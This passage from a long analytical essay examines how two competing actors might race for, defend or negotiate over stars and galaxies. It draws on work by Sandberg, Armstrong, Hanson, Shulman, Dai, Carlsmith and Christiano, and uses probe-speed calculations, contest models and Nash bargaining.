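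A could prevent this by sending a probe directly to every star. But at the table's rate for light antimatter probes, sending one to each of 10²² stars would take about 16 million years. A could send several probes to each galaxy instead, but B could do the same. A would then have to rely on a rule that the first probe to land owns the whole galaxy, and B might not accept that rule.

This escape does not work within the Milky Way. Probes to the galaxy's other stars all leave from the solar system, and Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilization could launch probes to every star in the galaxy about as quickly as to every other galaxy. If A launched probes to all of these stars before B started, B would be late to every one.

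*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more extreme example of a late launch that succeeds. It describes hypothetical probes that gather material and copy themselves without stopping, so that they reach every part of a galaxy in a single pass. They could leave 10,000 years after ordinary probes of the same speed and still claim most of a large galaxy, because the ordinary probes would have to spread out from their first landing sites. A commenter objected that a moving probe must accelerate everything it collects to its own speed, which takes a huge amount of energy. The author agreed but thought a probe could keep up a high average speed by stopping rarely. The design is speculative, but many ordinary probes aimed at different parts of the galaxy would have a similar effect.

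### How a small difference in speed offsets a delay

So far B's probes have flown exactly as fast as A's. If B's are slightly faster, they can overtake. Over a distance of x light years, a delay of D years does not matter if

x/v₁ − x/v₂ > D

where v₁ and v₂ are A's and B's speeds as fractions of the speed of light. Over a billion light years at close to light speed, B can offset half a year with a speed advantage of about one part in two billion. (This ignores cosmic expansion, which changes the figure but not its tiny size.)

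Over short distances, B needs a much larger speed advantage. To reach a star four light years away at the same time as A, B would have to fly 2.6% faster if A flew at 20% of light speed, 6.7% faster if A flew at 50%, and 11% faster if A flew at 80%. If A flew at 99%, B would have to exceed the speed of light to overtake A on the way to any star within about 50 light years.

Chance could also change the order of arrival. No two probes will take exactly the same time to travel a billion light years, since they may meet different amounts of gas, make different course corrections or need repairs. If random variation in each journey has a standard deviation of one year, a B probe that leaves half a year late still arrives first 36% of the time. With a standard deviation of ten years, which is only one part in 100 million of the journey time, it arrives first 49% of the time, so the late start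 hardly matters. But if journey times vary by only a month or so, A's probe arrives first nearly every time.

Carl Shulman made a similar point on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), about two civilizations that start near each other. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first could also spread at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives once no unclaimed galaxies remained. Its probes would have to carry instructions for this later work, but Shulman thought that might slow them by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days, which he considered negligible compared with random events such as meteorite impacts.

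Shulman also explained that if resources were unlimited, the faster civilization would eventually surround the slower one, however small the difference in speed. But cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel, so the race ends before a speed difference of one part in a trillion matters. This applies to B if a scruple it keeps in space makes its probes slightly slower. A fixed delay does not grow with distance, so an unlimited universe would not make B's late start any worse.

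Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about competition in space, agreed in the comments that such a strategy could work, but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. An actor has to compete as hard as its rivals for billions of years before pursuing what it values. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that patience.

### Waiting for faster ships

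If technology is still improving when the first probes leave, a later and faster probe may overtake them, as Armstrong argued. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when travellers should stop waiting. If a trip would take τ₀ years with today's engines and speeds double every h years, the total time until arrival for someone who waits t years is

t + τ₀/2^(t/h)

Waiting another year delays departure but shortens the trip, at first by more than a year. The best time to leave is when waiting another year would shorten the trip by exactly a year, which happens when the trip would take h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times.

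Kennedy's example was a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. In the passage that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reproduces, he assumed growth of about 1.4% a year and found that travellers should leave in about 635 years and fly for 145. The formula gives a trip of that length if speeds double every century. That would fit his assumption if the 1.4% was growth in energy, because speed rises only with the square root of energy when speeds are this low.

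Kennedy warned against waiting for a breakthrough. Overall growth combines progress in many fields, and he thought a single discovery was unlikely to change it enough to justify a delay.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used a much faster rate of progress. The top speed of vehicles rose about 17,000-fold in the 211 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, as measured in 2015, which is a doubling every 15 years. If that trend continued, waiting for faster vehicles would no longer bring an earlier arrival once a trip took less than about 22 years. Heller did not claim that it would continue. For Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, he calculated that this point comes when probes can reach 19.6% of the speed of light.

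Suppose the growth in speed does continue, and both actors can use the newest engines. Speeds rise by 2.3% in half a year, so a probe that B launches half a year after A's will overtake it on any trip that would have taken A's probe more than about 22 years. A could launch a second probe on the same day as B, but its early launch would still have gained it nothing. If the best launch date comes after both actors are ready, B loses nothing by having been ready half a year later.

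B can't rely on this for long. Once probes approach the speed of light, further progress shortens a trip very little, and a four-light-year journey can never take less than four years. Tiny gains in speed still matter on journeys to other galaxies, but even these will probably stop at some point. The actors will then know that no faster probes are coming, and launching earlier will matter again.

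### Why more energy can mean faster probes

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, examined what happens when two groups with the best possible technology race for the universe. He began with the limits on how fast anyone can go. Near the speed of light, energy depends on a quantity called the Lorentz factor,

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Moving a mass m at speed v takes kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², which grows without limit as v approaches c. Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Then γ = 1/f, and the probes' speed is

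v = c√(1 − f²)

If half of the matter becomes probes, they fly at 87% of light speed, and if a tenth does, they fly at 99.5%. A group can therefore have more probes that are slower or fewer that are faster.

A probe also has to brake. Sandberg calculates that even with a perfect rocket that expels light, a probe must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and 19.9 times as much to stop from 99.5%. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of 13.6 tons to stop from 80% of light speed, and of more than a billion tons to stop from 99%.

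A dust grain can destroy a fast probe. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive a collision with more energy than it takes to break all its chemical bonds, which is about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. By this rule, a 30-gram probe that might hit a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram could fly no faster than 13% of light speed. The limit rises to 63% for a one-kilogram probe and 97% for a ten-kilogram probe. Larger grains may be so rare that this limit hardly matters, and a group can also send spare probes. But the number of spares needed rises exponentially with distance and with the density of dangerous dust.

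The thin gas between the stars also heats and irradiates a probe. At 87% of light speed, a probe receives 46 kilowatts on each square metre of its front, over 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A long, thin probe could fly faster before it melted.

With these limits in place, Sandberg considers two groups that start at the same time and place, one with more resources than the other. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group completely preempts the poorer one. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its extra energy to make them faster. If the poorer group concentrated on a few destinations, the richer group could send faster probes to those and still have energy left over.

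B would lose everything here because it is smaller, even if it started on time. In Sandberg's example, two groups divide a solar system's resources 80 to 20 and launch probes with a total mass equal to the solar system's. The richer group's probes fly at 83% of light speed and the poorer group's at 55%. If A had 59% and B 41%, the same formula would give speeds of 78% and 71%. Over 200 light years, A's probes would arrive after 258 years and B's after 283. Over a billion light years, B's would arrive about 126 million years after A's, again ignoring cosmic expansion. In that time A could settle a whole galaxy, so landing on its far side would no longer help B.

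The richer group has to know where the poorer one is going. If each must choose without seeing the other's plan, they are playing a Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide their forces among many battlefields and whichever side sends more forces to a battlefield wins it. In the standard version, B's best plan is to give up a random 29% of the targets and compete on equal terms for the rest. It wins half of those, or about 35% of the total. Secrecy therefore helps B a great deal. Sandberg likewise suggests that the weaker group may want to launch early and secretly.

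### What a speed limit does for the weaker side

Extra energy cannot make either side's probes faster once both sides have reached the highest speed their probes can withstand. The probes in the example above were extremely heavy. If the whole fleet weighed a thousandth as much, A would have enough energy for a γ of 587 and B for a γ of 415. But even Sandberg's thin probe would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of 96. If no better material existed, both sides would have far more energy than they could use, so their probes would fly at the same maximum speed and arrive together despite A's larger share of the Sun.

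A would still have more probes, so it could send more spares, launch at every target sooner and compete for more targets at once. If luck alone decided who reached each galaxy first, A would have more chances to win. Sandberg compares probes at the speed limit to lottery tickets. If each ticket were equally likely to win, B would get 41%, its share of the tickets.

This works only if the limit is a hard one, because even a small difference in speed matters over long distances. Extra speed takes a lot of energy with a fusion rocket, so if A's probes fly at 80% of light speed and B has 71% as much energy for the same number of probes, B's will fly at about 79.1%. Over a billion light years, they will arrive 14 million years after A's. Dust may not provide a hard limit either, because a richer group can build heavier probes with more shielding. Heat and radiation are more promising candidates,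 although Sandberg notes that sturdier materials, if they are possible, would remove both constraints.

### Settling nearby stars first

The poorer group could also gather more resources before it sends probes to distant targets. In Sandberg's example, the group with 80% of the resources sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. If the group with 20% did the same, its probes would arrive after 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for one fast launch, its probes can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it must gather resources for more than seven years, or its probes will be too slow, and for less than 40, or they will leave too late.

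In the same calculation, B could reach the destination after about 212 years with 41% of the resources if it settled nearby first. It would arrive long before A if A launched directly. If A also settled nearby first, it would arrive after about 211 years, so the gap between them would shrink from 25 years to about one.

These figures assume that each group can find its own unclaimed stars nearby. Sandberg points out that the richer group makes a serious mistake if it leaves those stars alone, because it could claim them with faster probes and then launch at distant targets. The example also assumes that settlers can use a star's resources almost at once. If they need about 40 years, as Sandberg estimates, the group with 20% would arrive after about 254 years and lose to its rival. B would arrive after about 252 years, only six years ahead of A's direct launch. The strategy would fail for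 destinations within about 40 light years, but the extra wait would hardly matter on a journey to another galaxy.

Stopping on the way can help slower probes too. Cosmic expansion gradually reduces a coasting probe's speed relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 50% of light speed can reach 86% farther if it stops every billion years to accelerate again. At 80% of light speed, the gain is 60%. B could reach galaxies this way that are too distant for a single launch, but it could not get there before a faster rival that also made such stops.

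### Whether near-maximum speed is cheap

B's prospects therefore depend on how many resources it takes to fly about as fast as anyone can. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and Wei Dai have disagreed about this in an online discussion of the strategy-stealing assumption. Greenblatt thought that a tiny fraction of an actor's resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly maximum speed, so using more would hardly help. He added that he had not looked into it seriously and might be wrong.

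Dai replied with an argument written by a language model that matched his own view. The energy needed to accelerate a probe grows without limit as it nears the speed of light, and a probe that has to brake needs extra fuel. Two rivals that each want to arrive first must therefore keep increasing the energy they use, and both could burn much of what they are competing for.

Another participant answered that when ships already travel at very nearly the speed of light, going slightly faster gives no meaningful advantage. Settlers would also need time to turn new resources into speed, and by then the fastest probes would be far ahead. Dai conceded that his first argument was not conclusive, but suggested that actors could still gain by sending more ships, including warships, instead of faster ones.

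A probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram as one travelling at 99%, and it reaches a galaxy a billion light years away about nine million years sooner. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves about 900,000 more years. These savings would not matter to a civilization with no rivals, since they shorten a billion-year journey by less than 1%. But if the first to arrive takes the galaxy, a lead of 900,000 years is more than enough to win it.

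Greenblatt is probably right that high speed takes little energy compared with the resources it opens up. Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion in *Space races*, and Armstrong and Sandberg's longest launch programme for light replicators uses only six hours of sunlight. But a little extra speed could still matter in a race. At 99% of light speed, B could make up for its half-year delay over a billion light years by using about three parts in 100 million more energy per probe. A could cancel that gain with a similarly small increase, and B could respond again. This exchange ends only when one side runs out of energy, decides that the prize is no longer worth it, or reaches the highest speed a probe can survive. B does best if both actors reach that speed while they still have energy to spare.

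### What growing bacteria show

Competition for galaxies can't be tested by experiment, but biologists have watched populations compete for empty territory. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2008), Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues mixed two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed only in the colour they glowed. They put a droplet of about a million cells in the middle of a dish of nutrient gel and photographed the colony for four days as it spread.

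The strains began thoroughly mixed, but the growing colony soon separated into patches of a single colour that widened towards its edge. Only cells in a band about 0.07 mm wide at the edge could produce descendants that spread into new territory. Behind that band, the pattern of colours no longer changed. When the patches on either side of a third met in front of it, they cut it off from the edge, and its descendants never reached new territory. The trapped bacteria were no slower or weaker than the others and were cut off because of chance events in the first stages of growth.

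In another colony, founded by about a thousand cells, one strain made up 5% of the mixture. Only two of its patches reached the edge of the mature colony. The team repeated the experiment with yeast and saw the same kind of separation, although many more patches survived.

*Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008) explains why some patches last. The boundaries between patches wander at random, and a patch is lost when its two boundaries meet. If the colony advances in a straight line, one colour eventually takes over the whole front. In a round colony, the front keeps getting longer, which pulls the boundaries apart, so several patches can survive permanently. If a mutation makes one patch grow faster, it spreads sideways and takes territory from its neighbours.

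This resembles B's situation. A small early setback could permanently cut B off from new territory, even if its probes are as good as A's. But if B holds its own part of an expanding spherical front, the front's growth could protect B's share. A lasting speed advantage for A would be more dangerous, because A's part of the front would then spread at B's expense.

The comparison has serious limits. Both strains started at the same time, so the experiments show the effects of chance, not of a half-year head start. The bacteria could not swim, and they spread across a flat surface. García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024), in *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*, grew mixed colonies inside a gel, but noted that three-dimensional experiments are rare. Most importantly, a bacterium trapped behind the front cannot get past its neighbours, whereas B's probes could fly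 past A's settlements to any galaxy that A had not yet reached.

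## Whether claims can be defended, and what racing wastes

A's head start gives it a lasting share of the stars only if it can hold the ones it reaches, and B keeps the rest only if A cannot take them by force.

Conditions are defence-dominant when holding a resource takes much less effort than seizing it by force, and offence-dominant when seizing it takes less. If defence is dominant, the division that the race produced will last. Suppose A gets to 59% of the stars first and B to 41%. Each then keeps what it has, so B's early loss is permanent even if B later becomes the stronger of the two. If offence is dominant, it hardly matters who arrived first, because whoever is stronger later can take the other's stars. B could recover its early loss this way if it had caught up with A in the meantime. If it was still 0.71 of A's size, it would probably also lose the 41% that it would have kept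 under defence dominance.

### How strong defence might be

Nobody can test whether defence would dominate between the stars, so the published figures are judgements. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, Greenblatt put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80%. He reasoned that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever gets to some resources first can use a small fraction of them to protect the rest, unless an attacker uses far more. As a counterargument, he said that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge, in which case an actor would have to build less efficient ones or accept the risk. Carlsmith was surprised at how often people tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender.

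The Effective Altruism Forum post that divides the contest into three stages estimates that, between two stars that each have a Dyson swarm, a defender needs about a fifth of the energy that an attacker uses, and possibly as little as a twentieth. A cloud of debris around the defender's star would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest, so the defender could move its collectors. The defender also sees the attack as it happens and has energy and material close by. An attacker 100 light years away aims at what was there a century ago, and after the strike it waits another century to learn whether it hit anything. By then a surviving defender may have rebuilt. The attacker must also occupy the system, perhaps against ships that the defender kept outside it.

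If the ratio of five applies to all of A's and B's resources, B can hold out against everything A has as long as B controls more than a sixth of the total. With 41% of the total, B would need to put about 28% of its own resources into defence. A continuing shortfall could leave B with 8%, in which case it would lose. At a ratio of 20, B would need only about 5% of the total to survive.

This treats each side's territory as a single target, but A could direct the output of six swarms at one of B's stars. It would recover that energy by running the captured star for six times as long as the attack lasted. A ratio of five might therefore not be enough to make conquest a net loss, unless the fighting left little worth capturing.

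The AI researcher Beren Millidge has analysed war between two neighbouring galaxies, each under the control of a civilization with the best possible technology. Rob Wiblin summarized the analysis for 80,000 Hours in 2026. It considers three weapons:

1. Lasers arrive without warning, and a whole galaxy's worth of them could blow a planet apart almost instantly. But across 2.5 million light years, the attacker aims at positions that are 5 million years out of date when the beam lands. It can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course.

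2. Projectiles at 90% of light speed can steer towards their targets. They also give up to 250,000 years of warning, and the defender only has to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.

3. Invasion ships must carry fuel for braking, which makes them costly to launch, as a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains. Their exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years.

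Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that a relatively short settlement phase of a few million years will almost entirely determine how the universe is divided in the long term. The essay *Colder Wars* takes the opposite view, that mutual deterrence will fail in space and pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. Millidge argues that a civilization can survive a first strike and hit back if it has scattered its industry among billions of moving habitats.

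### Before a claim is secure

A defender has these advantages only if it is well prepared and far away. Inside the solar system, A's lasers would reach B's collectors within minutes or hours, so neither side could rely on the other having outdated information. If one side became much stronger, distance would give the other little protection.

A newly settled star is also hard to defend. The three-stages post predicts that fights between spacecraft will favour the attacker, and estimates that a new settlement might need about 20 years to build a basic Dyson swarm. If B's probes arrive half a year after A's, A will have built almost nothing there. The post predicts a close fight at this point, decided by the relative power of the two sides. So A might have to fight for each star even after reaching it first. Most of its half-year lead would be of little use in that fight, but its larger fleet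 would help a lot.

B is also vulnerable because it wants to preserve Earth's biosphere, which cannot move out of the way of an attack. Millidge advises leaving predictable orbits, but B could do this only with its industry. A could threaten to destroy Earth unless B gave up some of its stars, and if A did not care about Earth, B could not make the same threat in return.

Wei Dai used a game to show how a cautious actor can lose its share. In a version adapted to A and B, B values winning at 3, a win for A at 2 and the destruction of everything at 0. A values winning at 3 and anything else at 0. B moves first, and each side can surrender, pass, or take a gamble that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying everything. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. If B passes, A will gamble, because gambling is worth 1.8 to A and passing is worth 1.5. Passing is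 therefore worth only 1.2 to B, while gambling is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. B therefore surrenders, and A wins without taking any risk.

B may not value a victory for A this highly. But B's position is weaker the more it would lose in a war that A does not mind losing, even if defence takes few resources almost everywhere else.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Actors can also waste resources without fighting, by racing for unclaimed ones. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race over a very long time. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up its resources for a while, and launch seeds towards other oases. Whoever lands first owns the oasis, and the model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend it.

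Let R be the resources a colony has available for launching, C the cost of one seed, and M the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The number of new colonies that each colony founds at the front is then

G = R/(C × M)

Suppose G is above 1, so the colonists at the front are multiplying. Some of them could pull ahead of the others by launching a little earlier or aiming a little farther, at the expense of having fewer surviving seeds. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G equals 1, when the colonists have no surplus surviving seeds to give up for speed. At a stable front, only one seed from each oasis survives on average, however many the colony launches.

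Competition therefore selects for colonists who use everything they have to keep up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the front instead of staying to build anything lasting.

Two of Hanson's other results are more favourable to B. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, colonists at the front do not launch until growth at home has begun to slow. If A and B had separate reserves of material, B would be catching up by then. The first wave also leaves behind resources that take too long to exploit, which a second wave could use. A patient B might prefer these to a race it would lose, but if A's descendants stayed behind to guard them, B could not rely on their being available.

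The model needs colonies that are free to follow different values, and enough generations for selection to work. A and B might prevent such selection by controlling what their descendants do. Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) likewise makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Sandberg notes that the original model has many short hops, whereas the long-range launches he studied with Armstrong involve few generations and use limited resources.

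Dai suggested in 1998 that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. In the email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out. If Dai was right, two actors that each held a large, undivided region would waste much less than thousands of small rivals mixed together.

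### Locusts

Most actors would regard this waste as a loss and could avoid it by agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith describes rivals who could not be part of such an agreement. His "locusts" want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximizer would object to this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. No trade would persuade locusts to stop the burning, and they would enjoy an arms race too.

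A is not a locust, but Carlsmith points out that actors may gain an advantage by coming to value growth for its own sake, so competition might gradually push A's descendants towards becoming locusts. He considers preventing anyone from creating locusts or letting them become powerful, but finds this frightening as well, because it could require a great deal of central control. Greenblatt was less worried. Given his 80% probability of defence dominance, he guessed that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

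As Shulman argued on Reflective Disequilibrium in 2012, a civilization with other aims can spread almost as fast as locusts. It can also burn resources for speed, as long as this increases the total it ends up with. The benefit of burning shrinks as unclaimed galaxies run out, and nobody who wants to use a galaxy has any reason to burn the last one. Shulman also expected few probes to turn into locusts through copying errors, because computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any mistakes.

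A commenter objected that this assumes an actor can efficiently defend what it has captured, and that otherwise it must put everything into attack and defence just to survive. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. He allowed that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that computers can do more with the same energy, but said an actor could at least use its resources quickly.

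### A contest for the next galaxy

Dai thinks that racing could waste a lot even between actors who are not locusts. In his discussion with Greenblatt about fast probes, he gave a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each spends part of what it owns, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. If the players spend c₁ and c₂, the first ends up with

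0.5 − c₁ + c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

Spending slightly more costs the first player one unit per unit spent, and brings in c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² units of the prize. The player stops when these are equal:

c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² = 1

Both players face the same choice, so they spend the same amount, c. The condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, which gives c = 0.25. Each player spends half of what it owns, wins half of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.75. Together they have 1.5 galaxies, but they would have had 2 if they had agreed to spend nothing and divide the second galaxy equally.

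Dai's players start out equal, but we can extend the model to an unequal start. When to stop does not depend on how much a player owns, so if A starts with 0.7 and B with 0.3, both still spend 0.25 and split the prize evenly. A ends with 0.95 and B with 0.55, so B's share of the total rises from 30% to about 37%.

If A starts with 0.9 and B with 0.1, B cannot spend 0.25, so it spends all it has. A's best reply is to spend about 0.22. B then wins 32% of the second galaxy, and its share of everything rises from 10% to about 19%.

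In the running example, B's share would rise from 41% to 44%. If the two actors competed for ten such galaxies one after another, treating each contest separately, B's share would reach 49%.

However, this result depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is worth more than about 2.4 times what A and B own together, both spend everything, and B wins exactly 41% of it. The first race out of the solar system is such a case, because the actors hold one star's resources and compete for billions of galaxies. B can catch up as the model describes only later, when the remaining prize is no longer much larger than what the actors already have.

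### Why the poorer side may gain

Economists know this effect from studies of conflict. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put relatively more into the struggle. The richer side gains only when conflict is decisive enough.

*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out the equations of Hirshleifer's model, in which each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Production creates a common income, and fighting determines how it is split. Suppose the income is the sum of what the two sides produce, and each side's share of it equals its share of the fighting. If A has 59% of the resources and B has 41%, each puts a quarter of the combined total into fighting, which is 43% of what A has and 60% of what B has. They then split the income equally, but half of their combined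 resources have gone into fighting.

B gains more here than in Dai's contest because everything produced is at stake. In Dai's contest, players keep what they do not spend, so A's original advantage is safe. Weak property rights can therefore help the poorer side, as long as a larger effort wins only a proportionally larger share.

The abstract of *The paradox of power revisited* describes a less encouraging model, in which the paradox holds for conflict within a group but not between groups. Less productive people give up less when they invest in weapons, so they do well against other members of their own group. But more productive groups find it easier to mobilize resources against outsiders, and usually win. A and B are outsiders to each other, but they are equally productive for their size, so B's disadvantage is smaller than that of a backward group facing an advanced one.

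*Fighting against the odds* (2005) considers repeated fights in which the winner of each gains an advantage in the next. Winning is then worth more than the immediate prize, and the fighting may become more intense as the two sides become more unequal. Control of the orbits closest to the Sun could be such an advantage. If A captured them first, B would have to fight for everything else at a disadvantage.

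### When slightly more effort wins nearly everything

We can make Dai's contest more decisive by raising each side's spending to a power m:

B's share of the prize = c_Bᵐ/(c_Aᵐ + c_Bᵐ)

Dai's version has m = 1, so an actor that spends twice as much as its rival wins two-thirds of the prize. With m = 2, it wins 80%. With m = 10, an actor needs to spend only 10% more than its rival to win 72%. As m grows without limit, the larger spender's share approaches the whole prize.

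The table shows B's share of everything after one contest for a second galaxy.

| How spending affects the prize | B starts with 10% | B starts with 30% | B starts with 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (m = 1) | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| In proportion to its square (m = 2) | 9% | 25% | 38% |
| The larger spender takes everything | 5% | 18% | 26% |

With m = 2, each side wants to spend half a galaxy, but B does not have that much. B spends all it has, A spends more, and B's share falls. The two also waste more. If B starts with 41%, together they burn about 0.9 of the two galaxies, compared with 0.5 in Dai's version.

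In the bottom row, A can guarantee a win by spending just over what B owns. If A starts with 0.7 and B with 0.3, A ends up with 1.4, and B can expect no more than its original 0.3. If B started with 41% and the actors competed for ten galaxies in this way, B's share would fall to 6%.

The result of Hirshleifer's model also reverses, but only when conflict is far more decisive. By a similar calculation, B would do worse than its initial 41% only if m, which measures how decisive conflict is, were above about 7. Fighting would then consume about 85% of everything the two sides had.

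The bottom row of the table covers preemption by faster probes, as in Sandberg's race between a richer and a poorer group. A hard speed limit would move the contest much closer to the top row, because luck would then decide who arrives first. If B could neither hide its targets nor match A's speed, it would do better to keep its resources and defend what it already held.

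## Dividing space by agreement

A and B could settle their shares before either expands far beyond Earth. Both have reason to, because an agreement saves the resources they would otherwise use up racing and fighting. If the agreement holds, B can then grow slowly without losing any more of its share, since reaching a star first no longer gives an actor ownership of it. But the shares depend on the rule they choose, and A's lead may help it get a favorable one.

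### Four rules

The table applies four rules to the running example, in which B has 22.6 units of industry to A's 32 after five years.

| Rule | B's share |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | between nothing and about 41%, depending on how late B starts |
| Economic size at signing | 50% at the outset, 48% after one year, 41% after five |
| Equal shares, per actor or per person | 50% per actor; per person, 50% with equal populations, 20% if A has four times as many people |
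| Auction | 41% if both bid all they own, about 50% if both can pay later from what they win |

A first-come, first-served rule gives B about what it would get from a peaceful race. David Colby Reed, writing for the MIT Media Lab, thinks the property rules now emerging in space favour first movers.

Shares by economic size, which Davidson considered for the solar system, give B a reason to sign early and A a reason to wait.

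Equal shares remove B's handicap, but the parties must first agree on who gets a share. If each actor gets an equal share, A could split into two nominally independent companies and claim two-thirds. Counting people instead avoids this, but according to notes from a Foresight Institute event on property in space, the headcount for a public dividend would have to be instantaneous, or people would have more children or migrate to get more of it. Digital people would make this problem far worse, because whoever owns more computers can run more of them. If A filled its 59% of the machines with people, B would be back at 41%. Using a headcount from a past date would prevent this.

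An auction should give each place to whoever can make the best use of it. An article in The Space Review compares someone who wants to build a shack on the Moon with someone who wants to build a rocket port on the same spot. Under first come, first served, the shack stays if its builder arrived first. If the land is for sale, the rocket port's builder gets it unless the shack builder can match their offer.

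B is at a disadvantage in an auction because A is richer. If both spend everything on many identical lots, B buys 41% of them. If there is only one lot, A can win it by bidding slightly more than B's entire 22.6 units. B does better if the organizers divide the proceeds equally. After both spend everything, each gets back 27.3 units, so B has 41% of the lots but as much industry as A, and could buy half the lots in the next sale.

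Another article in The Space Review objects that rights in space would be almost worthless before anyone could use them. It argues that no reasonable investor would bid even $20,000 for a lunar tourism franchise until the transport existed. Low prices would let B buy as much as A, but only if A undervalued the rights. If both expected to reach the stars, they would soon bid the price up.

### How an early handicap gets into a treaty

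A does not have to accept any of these rules, and it can compare each offer with what it would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such bargaining problems. If each side values resources in proportion to their amount, it gets its no-deal outcome plus half of the gain from agreeing. Let a and b be the fractions of all resources that A and B would end up with if talks failed. Then

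B's share = b + (1 − a − b)/2 = (1 + b − a)/2

For example, suppose that without a deal A would get 60% and B 10%, and conflict would destroy the other 30%. With a deal, each side gets half of that 30% as well, so A receives 75% and B 25%. B does much better than it would in a conflict, but it still gets far less than half because its share without a deal would have been so small.

The table shows how B's share changes with the alternative to agreement.

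| What happens without a deal | A gets | B gets | Lost | B's share under a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They divide everything by size and waste nothing | 59% | 41% | 0% | 41% |
| They burn half and divide the rest by size | 29% | 21% | 50% | 46% |
| A wins most of a costly conflict | 60% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| A takes everything but burns 30% doing so | 70% | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| A takes everything at no cost | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
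| They destroy everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An agreement therefore doesn't erase B's early loss. If the alternative is a peaceful division by size, B's share under the treaty reflects the whole loss. The more both sides would waste without a deal, the closer B's share gets to half. But if a short lead would let A preempt B with few resources, A would gain almost nothing from a treaty and have no reason to offer B much.

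Nash's solution is a benchmark rather than a forecast. It assumes that the two sides are equally skilled and patient negotiators who know what would happen if talks failed.

### When to sign

Signing an agreement at the outset, while B is still A's equal, would not necessarily secure B half of space. Each side bargains according to the outcome it expects, and A can foresee that B's limit will slow B down. If both expect a peaceful 59–41 division in five years, A can demand 59% today. B could threaten to drop its limit if talks fail, which would reduce A's expected outcome to half. This threat only works if A believes that B would sacrifice the biosphere for a larger share of space.

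Signing early helps more if nobody knows who will be ahead. In an essay on separating deliberation (working out what we want) from competition, Christiano imagines two people who would both like to promise each other respect while neither knows who will end up with the power. If they negotiate slowly and the competition moves fast, one of them may be far ahead before they finish, and they will have lost the chance to agree in ignorance. He suggests that they could avoid news of the competition until they reach an agreement, or divide resources later according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to in ignorance, though he calls such approaches "pretty weird".

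A commenter asked Christiano how this would work in space, where competition would push everyone to launch as fast as possible and some ships would travel too far apart to ever communicate again. The commenter suggested several solutions, such as pausing before colonization, finishing the bargaining first, or sending digital copies of people along to deliberate on the way. Christiano was optimistic about all of these. He thought minds running on mature technology might be about a million times as fast as ours, which would give them a very long subjective time to bargain before any ship left the solar system.

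The commenter replied that biological humans would deliberate much more slowly, perhaps slowly enough that launching first would be worthwhile. Christiano agreed that they would be slow. He estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of all value, and guessed that speed would matter at first mainly for claiming nearby stars under first-come property rights. He expected humanity to give up such rights before colonizing, and to have strong global coordination by then. His best guess was that people would quickly agree to protect slow deliberators from "a huge competitive hit", though he thought it much more likely that something else would happen.

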